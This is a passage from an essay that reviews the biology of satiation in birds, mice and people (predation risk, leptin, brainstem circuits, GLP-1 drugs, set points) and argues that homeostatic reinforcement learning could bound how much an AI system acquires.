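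Predators had a smaller role in a much larger data set. Furness and Robinson (2018), in *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland*, analysed more than 900,000 captures of blue tits, coal tits and great tits between 1965 and 2017. Great tits in midwinter lost about 0.019 g a year on average, or roughly 1 g over the whole period for a bird of 18 or 19 g. Some of this may reflect changes in the time of day when the birds were caught. Allowing for that in one group of young blue tits made that group's decline about a quarter smaller. Furness and Robinson then estimated how far temperature and sparrowhawk numbers could explain midwinter body mass. At average conditions in 2000, a rise of one standard deviation in temperature went with a fall of 0.09 standard deviations in body mass, compared with 0.004 for the same rise in sparrowhawk numbers.

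The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Furness and Robinson's sparrowhawk counts begin in December 1974, so their model leaves out the years when the hawks were scarcest. The effect of hawks can also change over time in the model, and its estimates imply a fall of about 0.02 for 1975, five times as large as in 2000. The model also includes a steady trend over the years, which could absorb part of the effect of steadily rising hawk numbers. Still, temperature had a much larger effect than sparrowhawks, even in 1975. Furness and Robinson add that hawks hunt all year, but the tits became lighter only in winter.

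Furness and Robinson suspect that garden bird feeders contributed to the decline. Birds store fat to survive days without food, and a reliable feeder makes such days rarer, so birds may carry less fat even though more food is available. If they always stored whatever they could get, they would have become fatter. The effect of feeders is only a suggestion, because Furness and Robinson did not include them in their model.

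### Does fat make a bird easier to catch?

The usual explanation for why birds stay lean is that fat slows their escape from predators. A fatter bird has to lift more weight with the same wings and much the same muscles, so it should accelerate more slowly or climb at a shallower angle. Kullberg, Jakobsson and Fransson (2000), in *High Migratory Fuel Loads Impair Predator Evasion in Sedge Warblers*, tested this on the Greek island of Lesvos, where the warblers fatten up before crossing the Sahara. They released 30 wild birds one at a time into a cloth cage, waited for each to perch and sent a model merlin (a small falcon) gliding towards it. Fifteen birds flew directly away from the model, and video recordings showed their speed and angle 60 cm from the perch. Their speeds ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 metres per second.

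The table compares birds carrying fuel with those carrying none, and gives fuel load as a percentage of lean body mass. The figures come from the warbler experiment and the earlier work that Kullberg and colleagues summarise.

| Birds | Fuel load | Speed at take-off | Angle of climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedge warblers | 60% | 26% lower | no significant change |
| Blackcaps | 60% | 17% lower | 32% lower |
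| European robins | 27% | no change | 17% lower |
| Non-migratory birds after a day's feeding | about 10% | no measurable change | no measurable change |

The robin figures come from an experiment by Lind, Fransson and Jakobsson (1999), *Reduced take-off ability in robins (Erithacus rubecula) due to migratory fuel load*. Comparing robins by body weight per square centimetre of wing makes the effect look larger. Those with 0.19 g took off at an angle 39% lower than those with 0.13 g.

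Fat therefore makes a bird easier to catch, but the clear evidence comes from migrants carrying far more fat than a great tit does in a British winter. In non-migratory birds, the weight normally gained in a day's feeding had no measurable effect on take-off. Predators could still keep these birds lean through the risk of the extra time spent feeding where a hawk can find them, rather than the risk of carrying more weight.

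Experiments with great tits have not settled whether the danger from predators lies in carrying fat or in gathering it. *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk* reports a field study that used an automatic system to identify and weigh wild great tits through the day. When exposed to model sparrowhawks, the birds put off gaining weight until later in the day. This kept them light for most of the daylight hours and still left them with fat for the night. The delay fits the idea that carrying fat is dangerous better than the idea that gathering it is.

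Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, found no such response in 56 great tits caught in Sweden and kept in outdoor cages. The birds' mass did not change when they were frightened for five or six days with stuffed predators, a moving model merlin, alarm calls and people chasing them. Broggi and Nilsson suggest that different predators may call for opposite responses, which would cancel out when an experiment combines them. They also weighed the birds only at night, so a bird that delayed its feeding but reached its usual weight by dusk, as the wild birds may have done, would have shown no change.

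Larger birds appear to lose a larger share of their body mass when predation risk rises. *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks* reports losses of 6–16% in ducks, compared with 2–5% in small birds. The power needed for flight rises faster with body mass than the power available, so a heavy bird gains more agility by losing weight. Ducks also start with larger reserves. After the losses they were still about 50% heavier than lean or depleted ducks, so they had become safer from predators without coming close to starvation. A small bird in winter can lose less fat before it risks dying overnight.

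### How fast a body can use energy

An animal's metabolism limits its foraging even where there are no predators. It can exceed its normal rate of energy use in a sprint, but over weeks it cannot use more energy than it takes in unless it draws on its stores. Biologists usually express the rate it can sustain as a multiple of its resting metabolic rate. *Metabolic responses of predators to prey density* (2022) cites a review of 37 vertebrate species in which most sustained rates were between 1.5 and 5 times the resting rate. A few animals, including breeding birds and Antarctic fur seals, reached nearly 7 times the resting rate, which is close to the maximum.

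The ceiling could have several causes. The gut may be unable to absorb food any faster. The body may be unable to shed heat fast enough, since most of the energy an animal uses ends up as heat. Or the muscles and other working tissues may have reached their own maximum. These explanations make different predictions. For example, the ceiling should rise in cold weather if heat loss sets it, but not if the gut does.

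A limit on muscles or heat loss restricts how much energy an animal can spend, but the animal may still be able to eat more than it spends and store the rest as fat. Only the gut caps intake directly. *Metabolic responses of predators to prey density* reports that digestion sets the maximum intake of a wide range of predators.

These ceilings may themselves result from energetic costs, as a defender of the cost view could argue. Broggi and Nilsson note that an animal needs larger metabolic machinery to sustain a higher rate of energy use. That machinery uses energy even when the animal is resting, so natural selection should favour a gut or heart only as large as its benefits justify. This plausibly explains why a body has a certain capacity, but not why an animal stops feeding before reaching that capacity, since a ceiling limits intake without reducing the animal's desire for more.

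The counterpart in AI training is a hard limit, such as a maximum of 50 tool calls per attempt. This limit gives a model that has found the answer after ten calls no reason to stop there. If the engineers later raised the limit to 500, a model that had always used every available call might well use 500. A cost penalty is supposed to make the model less likely to use more of a resource even when it can. Evidence of metabolic ceilings is therefore good support for hard limits but weak support for penalties.

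### Why animals rest

Many animals stop foraging well before they reach any upper limit, which can save them a lot of energy. *Metabolic responses of predators to prey density* cites estimates that most of the lizard species in one field study used more than half their energy for activity, and some as much as 80%.

When food is scarce, the energy used in foraging is enough to explain why an animal would rest. If a predator burns 2 kJ for each minute of hunting and catches only 1 kJ of prey, it loses less by lying still. Some animals also reduce the energy they need. When Broggi and Nilsson cut the food of their captive great tits to half, and then to a quarter for the last two days, the birds kept their weight but lowered their resting metabolism by about 7%. Two of the four rodent species at Brown's site, the pocket mouse and the round-tailed ground squirrel, go further and spend the winter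 dormant.

But animals also rest when food is plentiful. *Metabolic responses of predators to prey density* lists studies in which birds, mammals, reptiles, amphibians, fish and invertebrates adjusted their foraging effort to the food supply. In most of these studies, effort fell as prey became more common. The paper attributes the decline mainly to falling hunger, because a nearly full predator that kept hunting at the same pace would use energy to find prey it would mostly reject. Digestion does not force a predator to stop hunting, since it can search for prey while digesting. Other studies cited in the paper found predators close to satiation even where food was scarce, and some that ate nearly the same amount over a wide range of prey densities.

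Energy expenditure alone cannot explain why an animal hunts less when prey become more common. Each minute of hunting burns no more energy than before and brings in more food, so an animal that cared only about its net energy gain would have at least as much reason to hunt. The explanation must also include either a benefit that levels off as the animal fills up or a danger that matters more as the animal has more to lose.

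## How mammals switch feeding off

A predator that hunts less as its stomach fills must have a mechanism that lowers its hunger. Biologists have studied this mechanism most closely in mice and people. Signals from the mouth, stomach and intestine end a meal, and their effects fade within minutes or hours. The hormone leptin acts over a much longer period. Fat cells release it, so its level in the blood rises and falls with the amount of stored fat. Another hormone, ghrelin, rises as the stomach empties and makes the animal hungry.

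| Signal | What raises it | Effect on feeding | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and touch of food | each lick or bite | shortens the current burst of eating | seconds |
| Stretch of the stomach and intestine | the volume eaten | makes a new burst less likely | tens of minutes |
| Gut hormones, including CCK, PYY and GLP-1 | nutrients in the intestine | reduce the size of the meal | minutes to hours |
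| Leptin | stored fat | restrains hunger, which becomes intense without it | hours to weeks |
| Ghrelin | an empty stomach | promotes hunger | hours between meals |

### Before the first bite

Many of these signals affect the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. It contains hunger-promoting neurons called AgRP neurons, after the agouti-related protein they release. Stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and destroying or silencing them makes a mouse stop eating. According to the older account, these neurons respond to hormones and nutrients in the blood, so their activity should decline gradually as the animal absorbs its meal.

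By contrast, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, found that the neurons respond to food before a mouse starts eating. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the light through an optical fibre in awake mice. An injection of ghrelin raised the signal by 71% within five minutes. A pellet of chow, offered after a night without food, lowered it by 37%, and 96% of the fall came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54%, and it also lowered the signal in mice that had eaten freely, whose neurons did not respond to chow.

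Chen and colleagues suggest that the change before the first bite stops the search for food once the animal has found some. It can't be a measure of energy absorbed, because the animal hasn't eaten yet. Digestion is slow, so without this kind of anticipation a hungry mouse could swallow far more than it needs before the energy reached its blood. A homeostatic reward for an artificial agent would face the same problem wherever the effects of an action take time to register.

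AgRP activity can also fall in anticipation of a meal that never comes. When Chen and colleagues put peanut butter in a container that let mice see and smell it but not eat it, activity fell by 39% within two minutes. The fall lasts only if the animal goes on to eat. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* traces part of the early fall to neurons that normally excite AgRP neurons. Those excitatory neurons became less active within seconds of food appearing and then gradually recovered, whereas AgRP activity stays low for at least tens of minutes after a mouse has eaten. The sight of food seems to start the fall, and food in the gut sustains it.

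A mouse's hunger neurons, called AgRP neurons, go only partly quiet when it finds food, which may help explain why it still eats. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues (2015) recorded individual neurons with electrodes. In mice with free access to food, AgRP neurons fired about 1.4 times a second in the morning and 7.6 times in the afternoon, after hours in which mice eat little. In food-restricted mice, firing dropped when food became available but stayed above the level in sated mice. The drop was clear in individual neurons but not statistically significant in the average of all 22, whose starting rates varied widely. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* offers the further explanation that these neurons release neuropeptide Y, whose effect on feeding outlasts their own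 activity.

Hunger can respond to an expected energy shortage as well as to an expected meal. *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice* reports that AgRP activity rose rapidly when researchers cooled the platform under a mouse from 30°C to 14°C within a minute. The mouse would soon need more energy to keep warm but had hardly had time to use up its stores.

### From the mouth to the gut

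Once an animal starts eating, the vagus nerve carries signals from its stomach and intestine to the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the brainstem. Physiologists long assumed that these signals build up as the gut fills until they end the meal. Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* by recording two types of brainstem neuron in awake mice: PRLH neurons, named after prolactin-releasing hormone, and GCG neurons, which release GLP-1.

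When the researchers infused a liquid diet directly into the stomach, PRLH activity climbed for many minutes, as the older account predicts. When mice drank the same diet, the activity rose within seconds of the start of each burst of licking, fell within seconds of its end, and did not climb over the meal. Sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, produced the same rapid response when mice drank it. Glucose produced a much smaller response in mice with a genetic taste defect.

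Ly and colleagues then used laser light to activate PRLH neurons only while a mouse was licking. The average burst of licking shortened from 111 licks to 23, but the number of bursts did not change. Silencing the neurons made bursts longer. When mice could choose between two identical bottles, they avoided the one where licking activated the neurons, but they drank as much in total as before. PRLH neurons therefore mainly control the pace of eating, perhaps by making food briefly less pleasant.

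GCG neurons responded more slowly, and mainly to stretch. A millilitre of air in the stomach was enough to activate them. After a ten-minute meal, their activity rose in proportion to the amount eaten. Activating these neurons for an hour before offering food reduced the amount mice drank in the next hour from 2.5 ml to 0.8 ml. The mice started fewer bursts of licking, but each burst was as long as usual.

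Hormones from the intestine also signal what the food contains. CCK (cholecystokinin), released when nutrients such as fat arrive, acts on receptors in the vagus nerve and reduces feeding. Experiments with nutrients infused into the stomachs of mice indicate that CCK, PYY (peptide YY) and serotonin all help reduce the activity of AgRP neurons. But a hormone's importance can depend on how the food arrives. A drug that blocks a CCK receptor abolished the response of PRLH neurons to fat infused into the stomach, but did not change their response to the same fat when it was drunk. The review *NTS Neural Subtypes and Satiety Pathways* lists CCK among the signals that activate GLP-1 neurons, but Ly and colleagues found those neurons largely insensitive to CCK.

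Later recordings raise more doubts about the role of the gut. Ly, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, imaged single neurons across the same region and found that most respond within seconds to food in the mouth and throat during normal eating. These responses did not need the vagal fibres from the gut, though gut signals altered how long they lasted. Some of the rapid input came from the hypothalamus, and mice needed that input to end meals properly. GCG neurons still respond to stretching of the gut, so the gut remains relevant, but these findings make it unlikely that a meal ends simply because gut signals add up across the whole region.

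Roman, Derkach and Palmiter (2016), in *Genetically and functionally defined NTS to PBN brain circuits mediating anorexia*, found that two groups of neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract excite CGRP neurons, and that activating either group reduces eating. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that mice can reach normal satiation without CGRP neurons, which many researchers had thought ended meals. Only about 20% of these neurons responded to eating, and the response was brief. The paper links them instead to aversive states such as illness. Nausea also stops an animal eating, so a neuron that suppresses feeding when researchers activate it may have no part in ending an ordinary meal.

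The evidence for other cells is better. In *Brainstem GLP-1 neurons modulate physiological satiation and drive sustained weight loss*, Jiang, Skoug and colleagues (2026) found that GLP-1 neurons in the brainstem determine meal size in mice, and that mice with more of these neurons gained less weight. In *Deep mining in the dorsal raphe*, Röhrdanz, Wulff and Balueva (2025) describe neurons in another part of the brainstem that respond to the presence of food, gut signals and hormones, and that make meals smaller when activated.

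Mammals use several signals to switch feeding off, so an error in one does not necessarily make the whole system fail. Sucralose activates the taste-driven PRLH neurons but not the GCG neurons, and air in the stomach does the opposite. Only something that tastes like food, fills the gut and delivers nutrients produces all the signals. They are only partly redundant, because each has its own effect, such as shortening a burst or delaying the next one.

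### The melanocortin pathway

Signals about the current meal and about stored fat both influence the melanocortin pathway in the hypothalamus. POMC neurons suppress appetite by releasing substances that activate melanocortin receptors, while AgRP neurons release a protein that blocks the same receptors. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the sight of food quietened AgRP neurons and activated POMC neurons.

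Cells with one of these receptors, MC4R, appear to respond more strongly as a meal progresses. In *Obesity dysregulates feeding-evoked response dynamics in hypothalamic satiety neurons*, the cells' average response to a portion of liquid food in lean mice rose from 0.12 standard deviations early in a session to 0.86 late in it. In mice on a high-fat diet, the response was strong from the start. Those mice also stopped eating earlier in the experiment, so obesity does not appear to simply weaken this signal.

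Inherited faults in the pathway can cause extreme hunger in people, and some cavefish and dogs also have altered melanocortin signalling. According to *Hyperphagia in rare melanocortin-4 receptor pathway diseases*, treatment with leptin helps people who can't make their own, but not those whose fault lies in the leptin receptor or further along the pathway.

### Life without leptin

Mice of the *ob/ob* strain make no working leptin. They overeat, use less energy than normal mice and become severely obese, and leptin injections reverse all of this. In *Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction* (2002), Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues gave daily leptin injections to three severely obese children with the same deficiency, starting with a dose meant to produce a tenth of the leptin level expected for each child's body fat.

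To measure appetite, the researchers offered the children a 4,400 kcal breakfast after an overnight fast and weighed what was left. They needed a meal this large because one child had earlier eaten all of a 1,670 kcal test meal. After two months of leptin treatment, the children ate 45–84% less, and more than 98% of the weight they lost was fat. Energy use did not change measurably in the two children who could complete the tests, so leptin worked mainly by reducing intake.

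There was no control group, but each child's responses could be compared over the course of treatment. Each child had periods when hunger returned, followed two to four weeks later by weight gain. When the researchers raised the dose, the child ate less and lost fat again after about four weeks. *Phenotypic effects of leptin replacement on morbid obesity* reports that leptin-deficient adults also responded to treatment, with their average body mass index falling from 51.2 to 26.9 in 18 months.

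Other things besides leptin can suppress a person's appetite. Before treatment, the three children who lacked leptin lost their appetite during infections, just as other children do. But when they were well they ate enormous meals, even though their stomachs stretched and their intestines released hormones. The signals that end a meal can substitute for one another, but they cannot replace leptin, which signals how much fat the body has stored.

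Extra leptin has far less effect than missing leptin. Most people with obesity already have high levels, and the review *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* concludes that adding more is not a general treatment. Farooqi and colleagues note that weight loss in people with normal leptin genes required doses at least ten times those that worked in the children. When leptin falls after a person loses weight, the brake on feeding weakens. *Impaired Leptin Signalling in Obesity* cites a comparison in which people with normal leptin genes lost about 15 kg and then used less energy than their new weight and body composition would predict. Leptin protects mainly against a shortage, whereas the set point in the earlier numerical example treated a shortage and a surplus of the same size as equally bad.

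The body has some defence against weight gain. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes experiments in which researchers infused surplus calories into animals' stomachs. The animals ate less, or nothing if the infusion was large enough, and kept undereating afterwards until their weight returned to normal. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. Nobody has identified the hormone responsible, if there is one. The asymmetry is therefore well established for leptin, but less so for weight regulation as a whole. It may also depend on how the surplus arrives, since many people gain weight gradually on food they choose to eat.

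### Moving the stopping point with drugs

Drugs such as semaglutide and tirzepatide activate receptors for the gut hormone GLP-1, and tirzepatide also activates those for a second gut hormone, GIP. They make people eat less without making food harder or more dangerous to obtain, so they are useful for separating satiation from the effort and danger of feeding. However, the nausea they can cause might count as a new penalty for eating.

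The best evidence comes from trials in which some participants stop the drug without knowing it. *Beyond efficacy* reports that in SURMOUNT-4, 670 adults lost an average of 20.9% of their weight during 36 weeks on tirzepatide. Half of them then switched to a placebo. Over the next 52 weeks, people who stayed on tirzepatide lost another 5.5%, while those on the placebo regained 14%. In STEP-4, a similar trial of semaglutide, people who stayed on the drug lost another 7.9%, while those who stopped regained 6.9%. According to *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation*, both trials prescribed everyone a daily deficit of 500 kcal and 150 minutes of exercise a week, but the advice to eat less did not preserve the weight loss after people stopped the drug.

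People regain more weight after stopping stronger drugs. *Post-cessation Weight Regain After Weight Management Medications* pooled 17 studies and found an average regain of 4.8% of body weight after liraglutide, 7.2% after semaglutide and 13% after tirzepatide. Results varied greatly between studies, most of which were not randomised. The studies also measured weight rather than meals, so they are only indirect evidence of a change in appetite. Still, drugs that act on satiation receptors lowered weight while people took them, and much of the weight returned when they stopped. How much a person eats before stopping evidently depends on signals that an outside intervention can change.

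GLP-1 drugs probably do not just imitate the brain's own GLP-1 neurons. Jiang and colleagues point out that injected drugs cannot reach most of the brain's GLP-1 receptors, and that activating the neurons suppresses eating independently of the drugs.

### Does body weight have a set point?

Regaining lost weight looks like evidence that the body returns to a target weight. *Physiological and Epigenetic Features of Yoyo Dieting and Weight Control* recounts that Kennedy proposed such a target for fat in the early 1950s. In his theory, the brain compares a signal from the fat stores with a set point and corrects any difference. Leptin, discovered later, is a plausible candidate for that signal.

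Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, prefer the settling-point model, in which there is little active regulation towards any particular weight. A heavier body burns more energy, so a person who starts eating more gains weight only until expenditure catches up with intake. The weight at which this happens depends on genes and surroundings.

A simplified model can represent both accounts. Suppose a person burns 30 kcal a day for each kilogram of body weight $W$ and normally eats 2,400 kcal a day, which keeps them at 80 kg. If each kilogram gained or lost stores or releases 7,700 kcal, then

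$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \frac{2400 - a(W - 80) - 30W}{7700},$$

where $t$ is in days and $a$ is the amount by which daily intake falls for each kilogram above 80, or rises for each kilogram below. With $a = 0$, weight has no effect on appetite and the model has only a settling point. With $a = 20$, appetite works to restore 80 kg.

| Prediction | Settling point ($a = 0$) | Set point ($a = 20$) |
|---|---|---|
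| Stable weight if richer food adds 150 kcal a day | 85 kg | 83 kg |
| Daily intake just after stopping a drug at 70 kg | 2,400 kcal | 2,600 kcal |
| Weight regained in the first year after stopping | 7.6 kg | 9.1 kg |

Both versions predict that people regain weight after stopping a drug, quickly at first and then more slowly, so the withdrawal trials can't distinguish between them. The trials also can't easily show that a drug has moved the resting weight. In an extension of one semaglutide trial, participants were still 5.6% below their starting weight a year after stopping, and *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* suggests that the drug may have altered the settling point. But in the model a person is also below 80 kg after a year, because the return takes longer than that. Food intake would be a better test, because only the set-point version predicts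 that people will eat more after treatment than they did before it.

The overfed monkeys are hard to explain with a settling point alone, because the surplus changed how much they ate. Rats also eat more when researchers dilute the energy in their food. For people, the worldwide rise in obesity counts against a fixed target. Defenders of the set point can answer that chronic overeating moves it upwards, a possibility that *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* discusses. But a target that follows whatever a person has been eating would be hard to distinguish from a settling point and would do little to limit intake.

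In *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018) found no consensus and no consistent evidence from large human populations that biology controls body weight. They describe a compromise, the dual intervention point model, in which weight drifts with circumstances between a lower and an upper limit, and the body resists only beyond them. Leptin fits the lower limit well, but how the body would enforce the upper one is unknown.

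*The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* links the wide gap between the upper and lower limits on human body weight to predation. Fat can make an animal less agile, but human ancestors had fire, weapons and collective defence, and may have faced little danger from predators for the past two million years. Moderate fatness would then have reduced their fitness only slightly, and selection would have done little to keep the upper limit low. If that is right, the disadvantages of being fat in the past helped determine where satiation takes effect, even though a person who stops eating today faces no danger from predators.

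## The view that AI systems should be given satiation

People usually stop eating at dinner because they no longer want more food, even though it is within reach, and rarely to save energy or avoid a predator. Defenders of the satiation view think engineers should design AI systems to stop for the same reason. They argue that animals are moderate because, beyond some point, having more is no better and may be worse. A cost penalty discourages acquisition, but the system still gets as much reward as before for each thing it acquires.

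The best argument for this view comes from the earlier comparison, in which the agent with a fixed penalty per unit took far more when resources became more valuable, while the agent with a set point took the same amount as before. To choose the right penalty, engineers have to know how much each further unit is worth to the system, which may change once the system is in use. With a set point, they instead have to know how much is enough, and they can often get this from the request, as when someone asks for ten hotel suggestions. A set point also doesn't rely on acquisition being difficult, so it could restrain even the very capable agent that worried Bostrom.

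### Reward as the relief of a need

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger. His theory dominated the study of motivation for about two decades, but it couldn't explain why animals eat before they are short of food, or why people work for money, which relieves no bodily need directly. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) revived the idea in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* by combining it with reinforcement learning. In their model, an animal learns which actions lead to relief later, so it can value money or act before a need arises.

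They describe the animal's internal state as a list of levels, such as blood sugar, water and body temperature, each with its own set point. The drive is a number that measures how far these levels are from their set points:

$$D = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m},$$

where $h_i$ is the level of one quantity, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive rises. The homeostatic reward for an action is the reduction in drive that it brings about:

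$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

The simplest useful case has one need and a squared drive ($n = 2$, $m = 1$). Suppose the set point is 100 and the animal's level is 60, so the drive is $40^2 = 1{,}600$. A meal of 30 raises the level to 90 and lowers the drive to 100, giving a reward of +1,500. A second, identical meal raises the level to 120 and the drive to 400, giving a reward of −300, so the animal is better off refusing it.

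Each meal makes the next one less rewarding. From a level of 60, successive meals of 10 would give rewards of 700, 500, 300 and 100, and a fifth would give −100. A single meal of 40 would give the full 1,600, a meal of 80 would give nothing, and a meal of 100 would give −2,000. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing their theory by checking whether reward rises and then falls as meals get larger, because simpler models, which multiply the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, predict that a larger meal is always more rewarding.

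When an animal has several needs, a suitable choice of $n$ and $m$ lets one need suppress another. In Keramati and Gutkin's words, "one does not play chess, or even search for sex, on an empty stomach." Suppose $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and an animal is 3 units short of food and has no other need. Eating one unit lowers its drive from 9 to 4, which gives a reward of 5. If the animal is also 4 units short of water, the same food gives a reward of only about 1.9.

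The same curve makes the agent avoid risk. From a level of 60, a certain meal of 20 earns a reward of 1,200, while an even chance of 40 or nothing earns 800 on average. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, count this aversion to risk among the theory's successes, and it would be useful in an AI system that could gamble on a very large gain. But the yellow-eyed juncos described earlier fit the theory only in part, because a squared drive would have made the hungry birds avoid risk too.

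### Why seeking this reward keeps an agent near its set point

The earlier set-point agent was rewarded for being close to its set point, while Keramati and Gutkin's agent is rewarded for getting closer. They proved that this reward does not favour an agent that keeps drifting away so that it can return, as long as the agent discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each step.

Let $D_0$ be the starting drive and $D_1, D_2, \dots$ the drive after each step. The discounted total of rewards is

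$$R = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after the first appears twice. $D_1$, for example, is subtracted in the first bracket and added back in the second, but multiplied by $\gamma$. Collecting the terms gives

$$R = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\right).$$

The long bracket is the discounted total of the agent's deviations from its set point. Since $D_0$ is fixed and $1-\gamma$ is positive, maximizing the total reward also minimizes the total deviation. Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers paths that end at the set point.

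The table compares three ways of getting from a level of 60 to 100, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Reward without discounting | Discounted reward | Discounted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat 40 at once | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Wait two steps, then eat 40 | 1,600 | 1,296 | 3,040 |
| Fall to 20, then eat 80 | 1,600 | 960 | 6,400 |

Without discounting, the agent is indifferent between eating immediately and nearly starving first. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is one reason animals discount the future.

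*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives separate support for Keramati and Gutkin's choice of reward. It treats homeostatic regulation as one case of a more general mathematical problem, and the reward that turns this problem into ordinary reinforcement learning is the same as theirs. The paper also covers a version in which only deviations in one direction count. If only shortages counted, the second meal of 30 in the example would earn 100 and a third would earn nothing. Like the agent with a saturating benefit, an agent with that reward would have no reason to refuse the third meal unless eating also carried a small penalty.

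The proof assumes that the agent judges correctly how much a meal will help. Because digestion is slow, the animal in Keramati and Gutkin's model calculates its reward from the taste of the food, which predicts the effect on its internal state. This prediction can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes as if it will relieve hunger but contains no energy. An animal can therefore go on finding saccharin rewarding even though its internal state does not improve. A similarly biased estimate in an AI system would change the point at which the system stops.

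### The most an agent can earn

The two meals of 30 earned 1,500 and −300, a total of 1,200. That is the starting drive of 1,600 minus the final drive of 400. The drive of 100 between the meals made no difference, because the first reward subtracted it and the second added it back. The same happens in a sequence of any length. Without discounting, the rewards for $T$ steps add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T.$$

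A drive can't be negative, so the total can never exceed $D_0$. The animal can't earn more than 1,600, however many meals it finds. An agent that received one point per meal could keep adding to its total, so it would always have a reason to look for another meal.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, proved that this ceiling also holds with discounting, for every possible policy, and even when needs grow by themselves. An agent can't get past the ceiling by repeatedly getting hungry and eating, because its growing hunger counts as negative reward. If the level falls from 100 to 60 in four equal steps, the agent loses 100, 300, 500 and 700, and a meal of 40 then restores the full 1,600. Engineers who rewarded the relief but forgot to penalize the hunger would remove the ceiling. Their agent would gain 1,600 in every cycle, so it would benefit from getting hungry as often as possible.

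The ceiling limits what an agent can gain from any action, including stealing or seizing power. At a level of 60, the most it can gain is 1,600. At its set point it can gain nothing, but it would lose 10,000 if its level fell to zero, so it still has a reason to protect what it has. A ceiling also does not ensure that training will produce the intended behaviour. Metoyer's agents mostly failed at their tasks once they had an action that reset their needs.

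The ceiling also disappears if engineers add a separate bonus for each act of acquisition. Keramati and Gutkin use such a bonus to model very tasty food, which people eat beyond their needs. With a squared drive, meals of size $K$ and a bonus of $T$ for each meal, the agent behaves as if its set point had risen by $T/2K$. For example, a bonus of 200 on meals of 10 moves the stopping point from 100 to 110. If the level keeps falling, the agent also collects another 200 every time it eats, so its total bonus has no limit. An engineer who combined a homeostatic reward with a bonus for each document found or each dollar earned would create the same problem.

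### Fixed set points and preparation for the future

In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, the animal's levels change only when it acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an animal could reach its set point once and never act again. No real animal can live like that, but an engineer would want this behaviour from a system that has to find ten hotels. A system that has to keep a warehouse stocked is more like a living animal. The paper extends the theory to agents whose levels change continuously, even when they do nothing. Maximising reward still minimises deviation from the set point in this version, and the simulated agents learned to keep themselves supplied.

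An agent whose levels fall has a reason to prepare. Suppose its level is 100 and it knows that a shortage will soon take away 40. If it waits, its drive will be 0 now and 1,600 at the next step. If it first eats 20 more than it needs, its drive will be 400 at both steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 1,440 if it waits and 760 if it overeats, so it should overeat. Because the surplus also counts as a deviation, the best amount to overeat is about 19, not the full 40.

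Animals make similar preparations. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature was clear on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the signal but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

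Behaviour like this has two explanations. According to the theory of allostasis, the body shifts its set point to meet an expected demand. Alternatively, the set point stays fixed and the animal accepts a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the alcohol results in a simulation with a fixed set point, and Yoshida and colleagues agree that learning can make an animal with fixed set points look as though it is moving them.

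In an AI system, a fixed set point is easier to supervise than a movable one. Engineers can look up the target, and any surplus should be in proportion to a shortage the system predicts. If the set point can move, the process that moves it also determines how much the system acquires. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that set points that adapt to experience could explain drug addiction and obesity, in which people come to need more than they did before. An AI system whose set point rose with what it already had would lose most of the benefit of satiation.

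Engineers who give an AI system fixed set points have to choose them, and for many of the things the system might acquire, nobody knows how much is enough. Animals inherit set points that have survived millions of years of selection. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that homeostatic theories trace an organism's rewards to its set points and attribute those to evolution, so a full account of the organism's goals would also have to explain how the set points evolved.

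### Several bounded aims instead of one

An animal has to eat, drink, keep warm and sleep, and it can't make up for a lack of water with extra food. Pihlakas and Pyykkö, according to Metoyer, proposed testing AI agents in simple simulated worlds that emphasise bounded objectives like these. The hope is that an agent with several bounded objectives will have less reason to take extreme action to achieve any one of them.

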